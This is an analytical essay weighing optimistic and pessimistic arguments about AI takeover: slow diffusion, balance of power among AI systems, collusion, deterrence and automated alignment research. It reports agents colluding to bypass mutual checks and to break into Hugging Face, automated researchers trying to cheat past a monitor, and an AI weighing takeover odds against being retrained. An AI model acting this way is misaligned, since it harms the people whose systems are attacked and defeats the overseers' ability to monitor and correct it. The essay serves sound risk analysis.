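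Some companies also deploy AI with little caution. In 2025, the social network X updated its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took the chatbot down only briefly, and people went back to asking it questions. Hospitals may be careful with AI for decades without affecting how a company like X deploys it.

In its reply, the AI Futures Project argues that adoption of AI matters most in AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology well and can use a new model before outsiders see it. If AI speeds up their research enough, they could reach superintelligence while most of the economy has barely changed. The project expects superintelligence to then help remove the remaining barriers to adoption, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

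Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay because it involves classified systems and deserves separate study. This omission is reasonable in an essay about the economy but leaves a serious gap in an argument against catastrophe. In mid-2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Suppose one firm in a hundred becomes ten times as productive and the others don't change. If the firms were originally the same size, total output rises by just 9%, and an economist could fairly say that AI has not transformed the economy. But if that firm is building the next generation of AI, or an army, its own rise in productivity matters more than the average.

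Anthropic's engineers already rely heavily on its models in 2026, which supports the AI Futures Project's view on the speed of adoption. But METR estimates that the company's progress has only about doubled in pace, much less than the growth in its engineers' code output. This matches the joint statement's prediction that, before strong AGI, automating one part of research would move the bottleneck elsewhere and progress would accelerate, "but not dramatically so", although it is debatable whether a doubling is dramatic.

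Another prediction in the statement has been less accurate. Both groups thought that before strong AGI, AI "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods". Within a year, OpenAI had models working alone for days. These models still fail at many ordinary tasks, so they aren't strong AGI, but they make the distinction both groups drew between normal and abnormal AI less clear.

### Whether AI must learn from the world

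Narayanan and Kapoor think no company could reach strong AGI in private, because nobody can build it in a laboratory, for instance by making language models larger. It would have to learn from use in the real world, and the need for that feedback would limit how fast it could improve. The four stages would then form a loop, in which each improvement has to wait until people have deployed the last one and learned from it.

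"AI as Normal Technology" compares AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any person after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they need real streets, where errors can kill, so developers have had to expand the trials gradually over more than two decades. Much of what people know at work is also secret or was never written down, so an AI can't learn it just by reading.

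The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It argues that self-driving cars took so long because AI learns little from each example, and that future AI may learn more. In a comment on the reply, a reader who has taught people to ride motorcycles doubts this explanation. The reader says learners steer correctly almost at once, even though nobody tells them that the handlebars have to move in a counterintuitive direction. The reader suspects that evolution has already given people much of what they need. If so, a teenager's few months of practice aren't a fair measure of how fast learning can be.

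Learning more from each example would help in some fields much more than in others. If an AI needs a million examples of an office task and gets a thousand a day, learning the task will take almost three years. If it learns a hundred times as much from each example, it will take ten days. But if the task is to find out whether a medicine prevents heart attacks over five years, better learning might reduce the number of patients needed, but the trial would still take five years. An AI might eventually predict the result well enough to skip the trial, but it would first need to understand the body far better than anyone does now.

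AI research is closer to the office task, because many experiments run on computers and return results within days or weeks. This is the weakest point in Narayanan and Kapoor's answer. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that an AI that became extremely good at writing code in the laboratory might develop general skills that let it learn other work with little feedback. This is speculative, and the large gap between test results and real work at OpenAI and Google is evidence against it so far, but OpenAI's agents have become much better at real research tasks within months.

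Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement. In July 2026, Narayanan told an audience of AI researchers to take it seriously, although it didn't worry him much. In August, according to their list of essays, he and Kapoor published "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", which discusses two case studies. Even if they are right, self-improvement could begin with people choosing the problems and AI doing most of the remaining work.

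### How fast people are adopting AI

The two sides disagree about how fast AI is spreading now, as well as about its future. The AI Futures Project says AI appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that diffusion depends on how many people use a product, how often and for what, and that making it available isn't enough.

A study that both sides discuss found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and most people used chatbots so rarely that AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The researchers estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

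Those figures imply that people were about 25% more productive in the hours when they used AI. At that rate, even using AI in every working hour would produce a one-time productivity gain of about 25%. That would be large for an economy that grows by about 2% a year, but far short of a takeoff. For a bigger effect, AI would have to become much more useful per hour or do whole jobs by itself.

ChatGPT's usage numbers can also be read both ways. It reached 100 million users in about two months, but according to the guide, it apparently had only about 200 million a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users were choosing them on any given day. Use of these models jumped once ChatGPT began selecting the model automatically, which suggests that habit had held people back more than dislike. The jump also shows how easily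 a product change can remove that kind of barrier.

Surveys of professionals' AI use disagree so much that they must be measuring different behaviour. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Another study found that the share of lawyers using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, but it may count a lawyer who once asked for a summary the same as one who drafts every contract with AI.

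The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) cites a Gallup finding that the share of workers who use AI at work nearly doubled in two years. At its recent pace, the length of task that AI can finish doubles more than six times in two years. Capability has therefore been growing faster than use, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The comparison is a little unfair, since the share of workers who use AI can't rise above 100%.

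The wider economy still looked normal in the spring of 2026. Thompson noted that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Radiology is the best-known example. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within five years, but forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades.

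*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that these facts fit two explanations. AI may be spreading slowly, or the economy may be at the start of a J-curve, in which productivity stays flat or falls before it rises because firms first spend time and money reorganising. Economic statistics can't yet distinguish the two. Narayanan's statement that adaptation had hardly begun in software by July 2026 is evidence against the economy being far along a J-curve, but it is his judgement, not a measurement.

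Most of these adoption figures also date from 2024 and 2025, when AI mainly answered questions. They are better evidence of how people adopt a helpful tool than of how firms will adopt agents that can work alone for a week. Such agents could spread faster because they need less from the people around them, or more slowly because they can do more damage. Several US banks have reportedly restricted their agents' access since the incidents of 2026, the kind of caution Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

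### The predictions about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argued that the world is so unpredictable that skilled people are already close to the best possible performance in both areas.

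The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, illustrates what they mean. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know, certain events have a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 60% will score 0.22 on average, while a perfect forecaster will say 70% and score 0.21. No forecaster, however intelligent, can average better than that without more information.

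But more information could help a lot. If an AI used evidence that people had missed to tell which events had a 90% chance and which had a 10% chance, it would score 0.09. The AI Futures Project accepts that forecasting has some limit but sees no reason to put it at the human level. It argues that people in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Philip Tetlock later found amateurs who did better, and teams and statistical tools have since improved on individuals.

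The guide answers that human ability was never fixed. People improve by mastering new tools, including AI, so progress in AI can raise human performance too. This is a fair reply to the claim that evolution set a ceiling on human forecasting, but it makes the prediction less reassuring. If people keep up only by using AI, the prediction could come true while AI becomes far better than any person working without it. For safety, it matters whether people could still outthink an AI they couldn't trust to help them.

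The persuasion prediction covers only persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers would not strictly refute it, because donors may be glad to give, but it would count against the broader idea that skilled people are close to the limit of persuasion. The guide itself mentions people whose mental health suffered after chatbots flattered them and agreed with their delusions, which surprised most observers. Those cases show that AI can lead some people to act against their own interests without anyone intending it to, but not that it does so better than a trained manipulator.

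Neither prediction determines whether AI will spread slowly. Even if AI became the world's best forecaster, a hospital would still need years to change its procedures. If both predictions came true, AI might still transform research without outthinking the best people, because companies could run millions of copies of it at high speed.

### Attackers don't have to wait for adoption

Slow diffusion limits how quickly people hand important work over to AI, but it does much less to limit an AI, or a person using one, that breaks into systems. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about human criminals in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), where they write that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. For misuse, they therefore rely on a different argument, about whether AI helps attackers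 or defenders more.

The same reasoning applies to a misaligned AI. Hugging Face never adopted the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems in July 2026, and the Australian government never chose to give an agent access to its Medicare portal. An AI trying to control the physical world would still face some of the limits behind slow diffusion, because it would need factories, materials and machines. But it could start by taking over computers that others had already connected to what it needed.

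Slow adaptation can help attackers. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to put them at real risk. The habits and procedures that delay a hospital's use of AI in treatment can also delay its use of AI for security, while attackers use the newest model as soon as they can get it.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They admit that the US government isn't known for being good at the kind of coordination this takes. It would have plenty of time to improve if the economy changed gradually over decades, but attackers may act much sooner.

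## A balance of power among many AI systems

Attackers who adopt the newest AI immediately might still fail if their targets have AI that is nearly as good. LeCun relies on this argument. He told TIME in early 2024 that "smarter, good AIs" would take down any badly behaved one, much as police and armies deal with violent people. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he still dismissed the danger in October 2026.

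The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if anyone could download powerful AI. LeCun answered that many Americans own extremely powerful weapons. This is a weak reply, because police usually win by being much stronger than any one gunman. His version of the argument therefore depends on good AI staying ahead of bad AI. He expects this because he thinks open research speeds up progress so much that people with bad intentions will always trail behind.

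Buterin assumes less than this, because he allows the defenders to be somewhat weaker than the attacker, as long as an attack is likely enough to fail. In *My response to AI 2027*, he argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a third version, in which many specialised services replace one all-purpose agent. One service might design circuits, another translate, and another check the results. Together they could do everything a superintelligence could, but none would have a long-term plan of its own. But companies have since begun selling general agents, some of which can work alone for days. And if one model runs a hundred services, they may not be independent of one another.

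All three versions make assumptions about the strength of AI systems and about their aims:

1. No system gets far ahead of the others.
2. Defence is not hopelessly harder than attack.
3. The strongest systems don't all share the same unintended aims.
4. Enough of them side with people against a system that tries to take over.

### How far behind a defender can be

A company four months behind today's leader is a close rival, but the same four months could matter far more in a fast takeoff. The table shows how many times as capable as the follower the leader would be if both companies took the same path a fixed time apart.

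| Capability doubles every | 3 months behind | 4 months behind | 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1.7 times | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| Month | 8 times | 16 times | 64 times |
| Two weeks | about 90 times | about 400 times | about 8,000 times |

These figures only illustrate the effect of a lag and don't measure power, since an AI that can finish tasks 16 times as long as its rival can won't necessarily win a war against it. But they show that smooth progress isn't enough for the first premise to hold. To stay within a factor of two of the leader, a follower can never be more than one doubling behind, which is two weeks in the fastest case.

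The best AI models currently have a fairly small lead. Perrigo's article on the Hugging Face intrusion put freely downloadable models three to six months behind them. At the recent pace of Epoch's index, that gap is 3.5 to 7 points, which means the best models can handle tasks roughly 1.6 to 2.6 times as long. The real gap may be larger, because this comparison leaves out the leading companies' unreleased models.

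The table also assumes that the follower speeds up just as the leader did, only later. Suppose instead that the leader is four months ahead, and its AI then doubles the pace of its research while its rival does not speed up. After a year, the leader is ahead by 16 months of progress at the old pace. Rivals can prevent this by using AI equally well in their own research or by copying what the leader has done.

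LeCun doesn't expect such a runaway. He told reporters in Seoul in October that AI evolves gradually in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and rule humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). That is a good reply to fears of an overnight leap, but it doesn't address a leader that pulls away gradually over a year.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a rival company with a well-aligned superintelligence could foil any particular plan, such as a biological attack, if it prepared in time. But he thinks a six-month lead would probably be too big to overcome in a takeoff as fast as the one he predicts. He would be more hopeful if several US companies stayed within three months of the leader throughout. Even then, at least one of them would need an aligned system, and he expects the extra work of aligning it to delay that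 company by more than three months.

Davidson replies to Kokotajlo that six months seems fine, because an AI would need several years to build robots and factories on a large scale. So slow impact can partly make up for a fast takeoff, as in the argument from trial and error. It would help much less against hacking or persuasion, which don't require new factories.

A leader might also remove its rivals without fighting. Kokotajlo imagines the leading companies and their AIs buying competitors, forming partnerships with them or driving them out of business with better products. There might then be no second superintelligence when people needed one for defence. Davidson therefore sees Buterin's argument as a reason to oppose merging all advanced AI research into a single project. Buterin thinks giving one supposedly aligned AI a decisive lead could make people less safe, since nothing could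 stop it if it turned out to be misaligned.

### Whether defenders can use what they have

Buterin expects AI to eventually favour the defence in computer security. An attacker who alone has a superhuman tool for finding bugs will find many of them, but if everyone has such a tool, developers can run it on their own software and fix the bugs before release. He admits in *My response to AI 2027* that this is more optimistic than mainstream opinion among security experts. The reasoning is sound for new software, but fixing bugs before release doesn't protect a hospital that keeps running old programs.

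He argues similarly that a person facing a superhuman persuader would have their own AI, only slightly less capable, to point out the tricks. Kokotajlo asks who would build that defensive AI. In the branch of AI 2027 that ends in catastrophe, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the only companies whose AI is nearly capable enough have misaligned AI too.

Even a trustworthy company might not build the right defence in time. Yudkowsky, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, asks where people can find an AI that talks them out of delusions they developed while using chatbots, and why nobody built one beforehand. His example shows that people don't always build a defence as soon as they can. But it concerns a harm that most people hadn't foreseen, so it is weaker evidence about dangers that governments already prepare for, such as pandemics.

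Buterin's argument is also hard to reconcile with the argument from slow diffusion. If organisations take decades to adopt new technology, they will take decades to install sensors and filters, while an attacker can act as soon as it has the means. Buterin replies that AI 2027 already assumes a world that can build extremely fast, so it can't also assume that defenders will be slow. This is a fair criticism of the scenario, but a reader who combines the optimistic arguments can't assume both that adoption will be slow enough to limit AI and that it will be fast enough to protect people from it.

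In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin says defence works only if three conditions hold. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security. The leading AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. And the AI mustn't control information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves. Buterin thinks the first condition may or may not hold, depending on whether governments spread control among many systems or all rely on one supplier.

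Kokotajlo accepts that defences like these might prevent a sudden, total victory, and he suspects that a real conflict would be messier than the one in his scenario. But he doubts that the defences would win the war. France, for example, might have a power grid that no AI could hack and still lose to an army of robots built by American and Chinese industry.

Buterin's answer would be deterrence, which depends heavily on what the AI has to lose. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. If it values its present position at 60, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 60%. If its developers are about to replace it and it values its position at only 5, even a 6% chance is worth taking. Imperfect defences might well deter the AI Buterin has in mind, which already holds a powerful position, but they would do less to deter one that expects its developers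 to retrain it soon.

LeCun has argued for a different reason that defenders will win: specialised machines always beat general ones, so a machine designed solely to stop a rogue AI will beat it every time if the two have similar computing power. This argument is strongest when the defender knows what kind of attack to expect, because a general system could look for an attack that the specialist wasn't built to handle.

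### Why similar systems might fail together

The third premise doesn't depend on takeoff speed. However slowly AI improves, a balance of power offers little protection if every strong system has the same flaw.

One commenter on Kokotajlo's post points out that even hundreds of leading AI companies would all be training their systems with similar methods on similar data. In the catastrophic branch of AI 2027, the defensive technology would have to come from AIs allied with the attacker. Those AIs could fail to invent whatever would stop the takeover, or supply a poor version of it.

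Some evidence suggests that today's models make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were known by then. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Possible reasons include overlapping training data, similar feedback from human raters and similar network designs.

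A correlation that high can arise even if the models share no flaws. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. Suppose three people who had never met forecast a series of coin tosses, giving probabilities scattered around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of about 0.96, just because all their forecasts are compared with the same unpredictable outcomes. So the forecasting result is weak evidence that models share mistakes, and even weaker evidence that they share aims.

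The commenter's argument from similar training is more convincing. If reinforcement learning trains one company's model to put scores ahead of people, it will probably do the same to a rival's model. Optimists who expect alignment by default use much the same reasoning when they infer from current models' good behaviour that later models, trained on similar text, will also behave well.

This is a problem for anyone who holds both arguments. Suppose there are five leading systems, each with an 80% chance of being aligned. If their chances are independent, at least one is almost certain to be aligned, so people would have an ally. If their shared training makes them all aligned or all misaligned, the chance of having an ally is only 80%, the same as with a single system. In that case, the balance of power adds nothing to alignment by default. The real situation is probably somewhere between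 these two cases, but a balance of power helps less if future systems are more alike.

LeCun calls today's AI systems a "monoculture", by which he means that relying on language models limits what AI can do, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). His company is trying to build systems that learn how the physical world works instead. If he succeeds, the balance of power might become more robust, because his systems would be less likely to share the flaws of language models. But another optimistic argument, alignment by default, would lose much of its evidence, which comes from language models.

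### Whether AI systems would join forces

AI systems can share aims and still fight. Two generals who each want to rule the same country are enemies, while two conservationists who want to save the same forest will help each other, because if one succeeds, both do. Copies of a misaligned model might therefore compete if each cares about its own score or survival, and cooperate if they all want the same outcome in the world. Even copies that care only about their own scores might cooperate if working together raises each one's score.

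Recent experiments show that language models can cooperate in ways their overseers don't want. *PROVE* (2026) describes an experiment in which two agents work together over ten rounds and check each other's work. Each agent may approve the other's work only after reading the complete record of how it was done. But that record is thousands of characters long and the agents can exchange only a thousand, so the rule always requires them to reject the work. Whenever they do, they learn that the work was correct and the rejection was a mistake. Agents in this position can end up working together to get around the check, although nobody told them to cheat.

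This is a mild form of collusion, since the rule was unworkable and the work was good. But real companies also have rules that get in the way of good work, and an AI monitor that learns to ignore them may also approve bad work. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) found that agents can identify partners for collusion from hints in ordinary public discussion, sometimes without any instruction to signal. Another agent can understand hints that are too vague for a monitor to act on with confidence.

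Both experiments show what agents can do, but not that they would help one another take over. If they did, having many systems would not be a safeguard. Barak saw no very significant collusion as of March 2026, but in July, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents worked together to break into Hugging Face. Christiano now worries about an out-of-control swarm of AI models and thinks there could soon be billions of agents.

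The incident also partly supports LeCun's argument, because the Chinese model that helped Hugging Face end the attack was a weaker AI from another developer. But it helped only after the stronger agents had broken in, and the OpenAI agents that refused to take part didn't stop the others.

### Whether people could make a better offer

Even AIs with different aims might agree to overthrow people first. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Lukas Finnveden thinks several misaligned superintelligences would probably coordinate against humanity and divide what they gained if there were no aligned superintelligence to oppose them.

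Davidson asks why the AIs would make a deal with one another instead of with some group of people. A single AI that changed sides could expose the rest. Another commenter suggests that people might promise one AI 80% of all future resources if it defeated two others, much more than the third it would get by allying with them.

How much possible informers help depends on how alike the AI systems are. Suppose ten AIs are planning a takeover and each has a 10% chance of warning people. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one warning is about 65%. If they are so similar that they all make the same choice, the chance is only 10%. So shared training can also make a warning less likely.

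A third commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thinks no such deal could be genuine, because people couldn't enforce it against a superintelligence or verify that it would keep its word, and it would betray them once they stopped being useful. Davidson thinks people have an advantage because they can commit themselves through courts and contracts, whereas AIs planning a coup are by definition willing to lie and break the law, so they have less reason to trust one another. Revolutionaries often turn on each other for the same reason.

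Finnveden answers that the AIs might not need trust, because they could arrange for each of them to keep some power to hurt the others after the takeover. He also thinks it is less than 50% likely that people would credibly offer AIs a large share of future resources, even to save themselves. Davidson concedes that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making useful deals, while people might not. But he says an AI might settle for a small share if additional resources mattered less and less to it, and that a few people could make such an offer without everyone's agreement.

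People would also need to know which AIs to believe. Finnveden doubts that people could always tell which of two superintelligences was lying if they accused each other of plotting. Davidson hopes for evidence that anyone can understand, such as proof that one of them tried to copy itself off its developer's computers. AI Futures Project compares the problem to espionage, because an intelligence agency always has to worry that some of its own staff work for the enemy, while ordinary computer security can assume that tools such as spam filters aren't working against their users.

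The balance-of-power argument therefore also depends on early warnings, although a loyal AI could supply some of them. A rival system might notice a plot that people would miss. But people would probably need some evidence from before the crisis that the system reporting the plot was trustworthy.

### Whether a balance would protect people

AIs might keep one another in check indefinitely without protecting people. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved the balance of power among themselves by dividing up Poland, which ceased to exist as a state for more than a century. If people became as weak relative to AI systems as Poland was relative to its neighbours, a stable balance among those systems might not protect them.

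Optimists can reply that weak parties often do well among stronger ones if they all rely on the same rules. Most people couldn't defend their savings against an army, but they keep their money because the powerful also want banks and courts to work. Hanson trusted property rights partly for this kind of reason. If AI systems settled their own disputes in the same courts that humans use, seizing human property would threaten a system that protected them from one another.

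Trade gives AI systems a further reason to leave people alone, as long as people have something to offer. Human labour may not be enough, since a machine might eventually do the same work for less than it costs to feed a person. People would still own land, companies and power stations, but that ownership is worth something only if the law still protects it. The argument from trade therefore depends largely on the argument from law.

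The reply from law is plausible if many different AI systems need a neutral way to settle disputes, but less so if they can agree on new rules that leave people out. The powerful have often rewritten property law at the expense of the weak while still respecting one another's property. Human courts might be slow and easy to replace for AI systems that could communicate and keep agreements much better than people do.

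Whether AI systems keep following human law could depend on how quickly they gain power. Over decades, they may build businesses that rely on the law and would be hurt by abandoning it. If they go from assistants to superintelligences within a year, they will have had little time to become dependent on it.

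## Reasons for optimism that need neither slow takeoff nor language models

A fast takeoff would weaken most of the optimistic arguments, including the hope that AI systems will come to depend on human law. But several other reasons for optimism are stated without reference to speed or language models. We can test them by supposing that AI goes from matching people to far surpassing them within months and, separately, that the most powerful AI is nothing like a language model. Byrnes describes one such AI, a brain-like learner that takes whatever actions it expects to raise its reward. Two arguments hold in each case, though neither supports a very strong conclusion.

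### Arguments that survive a fast takeoff and a new kind of AI

The usual argument for catastrophe is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with almost any goal will seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this skips steps. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. And most people who want money or influence don't want to rule humanity forever. So pessimists have to show that many AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about harm to people, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

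Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to show something like this mathematically. They proved in 2021 that, in certain simplified decision problems, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour keeping one's options open. Suppose a patient AI can either shut down, which leaves it in one permanent state, or carry on and settle permanently in any of nine others. If we assign ten different rewards to the ten states at random, shutting down is best only one time in ten.

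Thorstad replies that designers could replace the single shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of harmless states that the AI can move between but never leave. In each, it would do something like count sheep. With 91 such states and the same nine alternatives, entering Dreamland would be best 91 times in 100. A sensible AI would notice that the dream states are much alike, but if that affects its choice, then counting states was never a good guide to what it would do.

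He also points out that an AI's values aren't assigned at random. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her doesn't make him any more likely to have grown up into someone who would harm her. "Power" in the theorem means only the ability to achieve one's goals, which an AI that wanted to save the whales would also seek.

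These are good replies, and they hold at any speed of takeoff. They also apply to most kinds of AI, although the comparison with the old lady assumes that the AI learned its values from reasonably good training.

Thorstad's reply to a less formal argument depends much more on language models. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which refused and gave the right moral reasons. He infers that an AI with a good grasp of morality won't pursue a badly worded goal to a disastrous result. A system that had learned from a reward written in computer code might lack that grasp. Even for language models, an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a model will do in the middle of a long task. For example, OpenAI's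 agents continued their attack on Hugging Face after writing that it was probably unauthorised.

Refuting an argument for catastrophe also doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% but would have said 12% if they had never heard of Turner's theorem. If Thorstad convinces them that the theorem is irrelevant, they should go back to 12%.

The other argument that survives, from Grace's (2022) *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, is that some tasks leave little room to do better than people. Nobody can beat a careful player at tic-tac-toe, forks are already about as good as they can be, and even a brilliant AI probably couldn't forecast the weather much further ahead than we do. These limits come from the tasks themselves, so they would apply just as much to an AI that appeared overnight or worked in some unfamiliar way.

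Unfortunately, conflict differs from making forks because being slightly better than an opponent can be a large advantage, and further improvement keeps helping as long as the opponent improves too. Grace accepts this and guesses that there is a lot of room above the human level in the areas that matter. Limits on what greater ability can achieve would make some takeover plans unworkable, such as any that required predicting what billions of people would do a year ahead, but an AI could choose a different plan.

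### Arguments that survive a fast takeoff but not a new kind of AI

Pessimists have long warned that human values are fragile. If a programmer listed everything people care about but forgot boredom, an AI that followed the list might fill the future with endless repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace thinks people make this kind of mistake when they write values down from memory, much as a child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose. AI systems that learn faces from examples almost never leave it out. If AI systems learn values as well as they learn faces, their errors might be no larger than the differences between decent people, which we already live with.

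This argument doesn't depend on the speed of takeoff. It does require an AI that gets its values from many examples of what people value, so it would fail for most other systems. It is also so similar to the argument for alignment by default that it adds little for a reader who already accepts that one.

The best objection is that drawing a typical face is much easier than drawing the most face-like image possible. If a program searches for the picture a face detector rates highest, it often finds a pattern that isn't a face. An AI that searched hard enough for the outcome its idea of "good" rated highest might likewise find one that isn't good, such as a world in which someone has tampered with every sensor so that all seems well.

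Grace also doubts that AI systems will be single-minded enough to be dangerous. An AI could try to make Walmart profitable the way a person in that job would, with plans and sales forecasts, and never consider manipulating everyone's brains. Companies might prefer such an AI, as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the firm's success in ways nobody foresaw.

This too could hold in a fast takeoff, but it would hardly apply to Byrnes's brain-like AI, which looks for anything that will raise its reward. It faces a serious difficulty even for language models, because customers will want AI to do things no person has managed, such as preventing every disease, and a system that can do them must be good at finding methods nobody has thought of. Many of those methods will involve acquiring resources or influencing people. In 2022, Grace could still imagine that people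 would mostly want systems that turn one thing into another, like a description into a picture, but companies have since begun selling agents instead.

The most ambitious hope in this group is that AI will do the alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether models that already help to build their successors could help as much to align them. If they can, safety work might keep up even in a fast takeoff, as Greenblatt hopes. Suppose a company's AI systems do as much work as 3 million people, and the company assigns a fifth of those systems to safety. In two months, they would do as much safety work as 10,000 people would do in a decade.

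In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported an encouraging test of the idea in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten common faults, including deception, flattery and cheating on tasks, and asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix them in small language models. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the model, ran the retraining for about half an hour on one chip, and learned how far the model had moved from its original score towards a perfect one. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers held back another test to check whether the improvements were real.

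The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on the test hidden from them and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose methods. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while six of the human researchers closed 20% on average. This comparison overstates the difference, because the agents tried roughly 150 methods and kept the best, whereas the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' best method for deception did 20% better than the best human one.

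A second experiment is closer to what would happen in a takeoff. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours trying to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. So a weaker model can do much of the work of aligning a stronger one, at least when there is a test for every fault.

Chen and colleagues picked these faults partly because public tests for them already existed, but the hardest problems have no such tests. The researchers contrast these faults with problems such as supervising AI whose work people can't check, where an automated researcher's mistakes could pass unnoticed. In September, after its models had broken into the systems of real organisations, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. Agents could therefore raise every score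 in such an audit and still leave the worst fault in place. Anthropic also hadn't tested whether the improvements last after a model has much more reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The automated researchers also sometimes tried to cheat. A monitor found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 records of their work, or 2.4%. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal them in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. At a rate of 2.4%, a million research sessions would contain about 24,000 attempts, and a monitor that missed 1% of them would miss about 240.

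If another kind of AI replaced language models, trustworthy language models could perhaps study it for us, but they would have much less earlier research to build on. The agents mostly refined published methods. On flattery, 98% of their proposals used a single known technique, which trains a model on its own non-flattering answers. Nobody would have published comparable methods for a newly invented system. If the new AI did the research itself, people would have to trust it before anyone knew how to align it.

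### Arguments that survive a new kind of AI but not a fast takeoff

To take over the world, an AI might have to escape its developer's control, avoid detection, acquire money and computers, gain a decisive weapon or political power, and then keep itself running without human help. If each step had an even chance of success, independent of the others, the plan would work about 3% of the time. Many superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, also think that killing everyone would be extremely hard.

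Some of the difficulty is physical, because exactly calculating how even a few atoms behave can require more memory than any computer could have. Scientists therefore use approximations and check them in the laboratory. An AI designing a radically new weapon would probably need experiments too, as Collier argued about biological weapons, and people might notice those experiments. This would be true of any kind of AI, including a language model or a brain-like AI.

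But a fast takeoff would make the steps easier. An AI far more capable than people might have a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, which gives the whole plan a 59% chance. The steps aren't independent either, since an AI clever enough to avoid detection would probably also be good at making money. And if one attempt failed, others could follow. With fifty separate attempts at a 3% chance each, the chance of at least one success is 78%, unless people learned enough from the early failures to prevent the later ones.

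Experiments would still take time, so a takeoff of months weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. The remaining claim, that impact will be slow, is also part of the argument from slow diffusion. The difficulty of killing everyone is a separate point, but it reduces only the risk of extinction. Conquerors have usually left most of the conquered alive, and people could permanently lose control of the future without dying out.

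Grace argues that a takeover would be hard because people are powerful mainly through sharing what they learn and working together. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. So we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat cleverer than any one person to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, working on it.

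She makes a similar point about corporations, which pursue goals that differ from most people's and can do far more than any individual. If the basic case for AI catastrophe were sound as it stands, she argues, it would also apply to corporations, yet few people expect one to end humanity.

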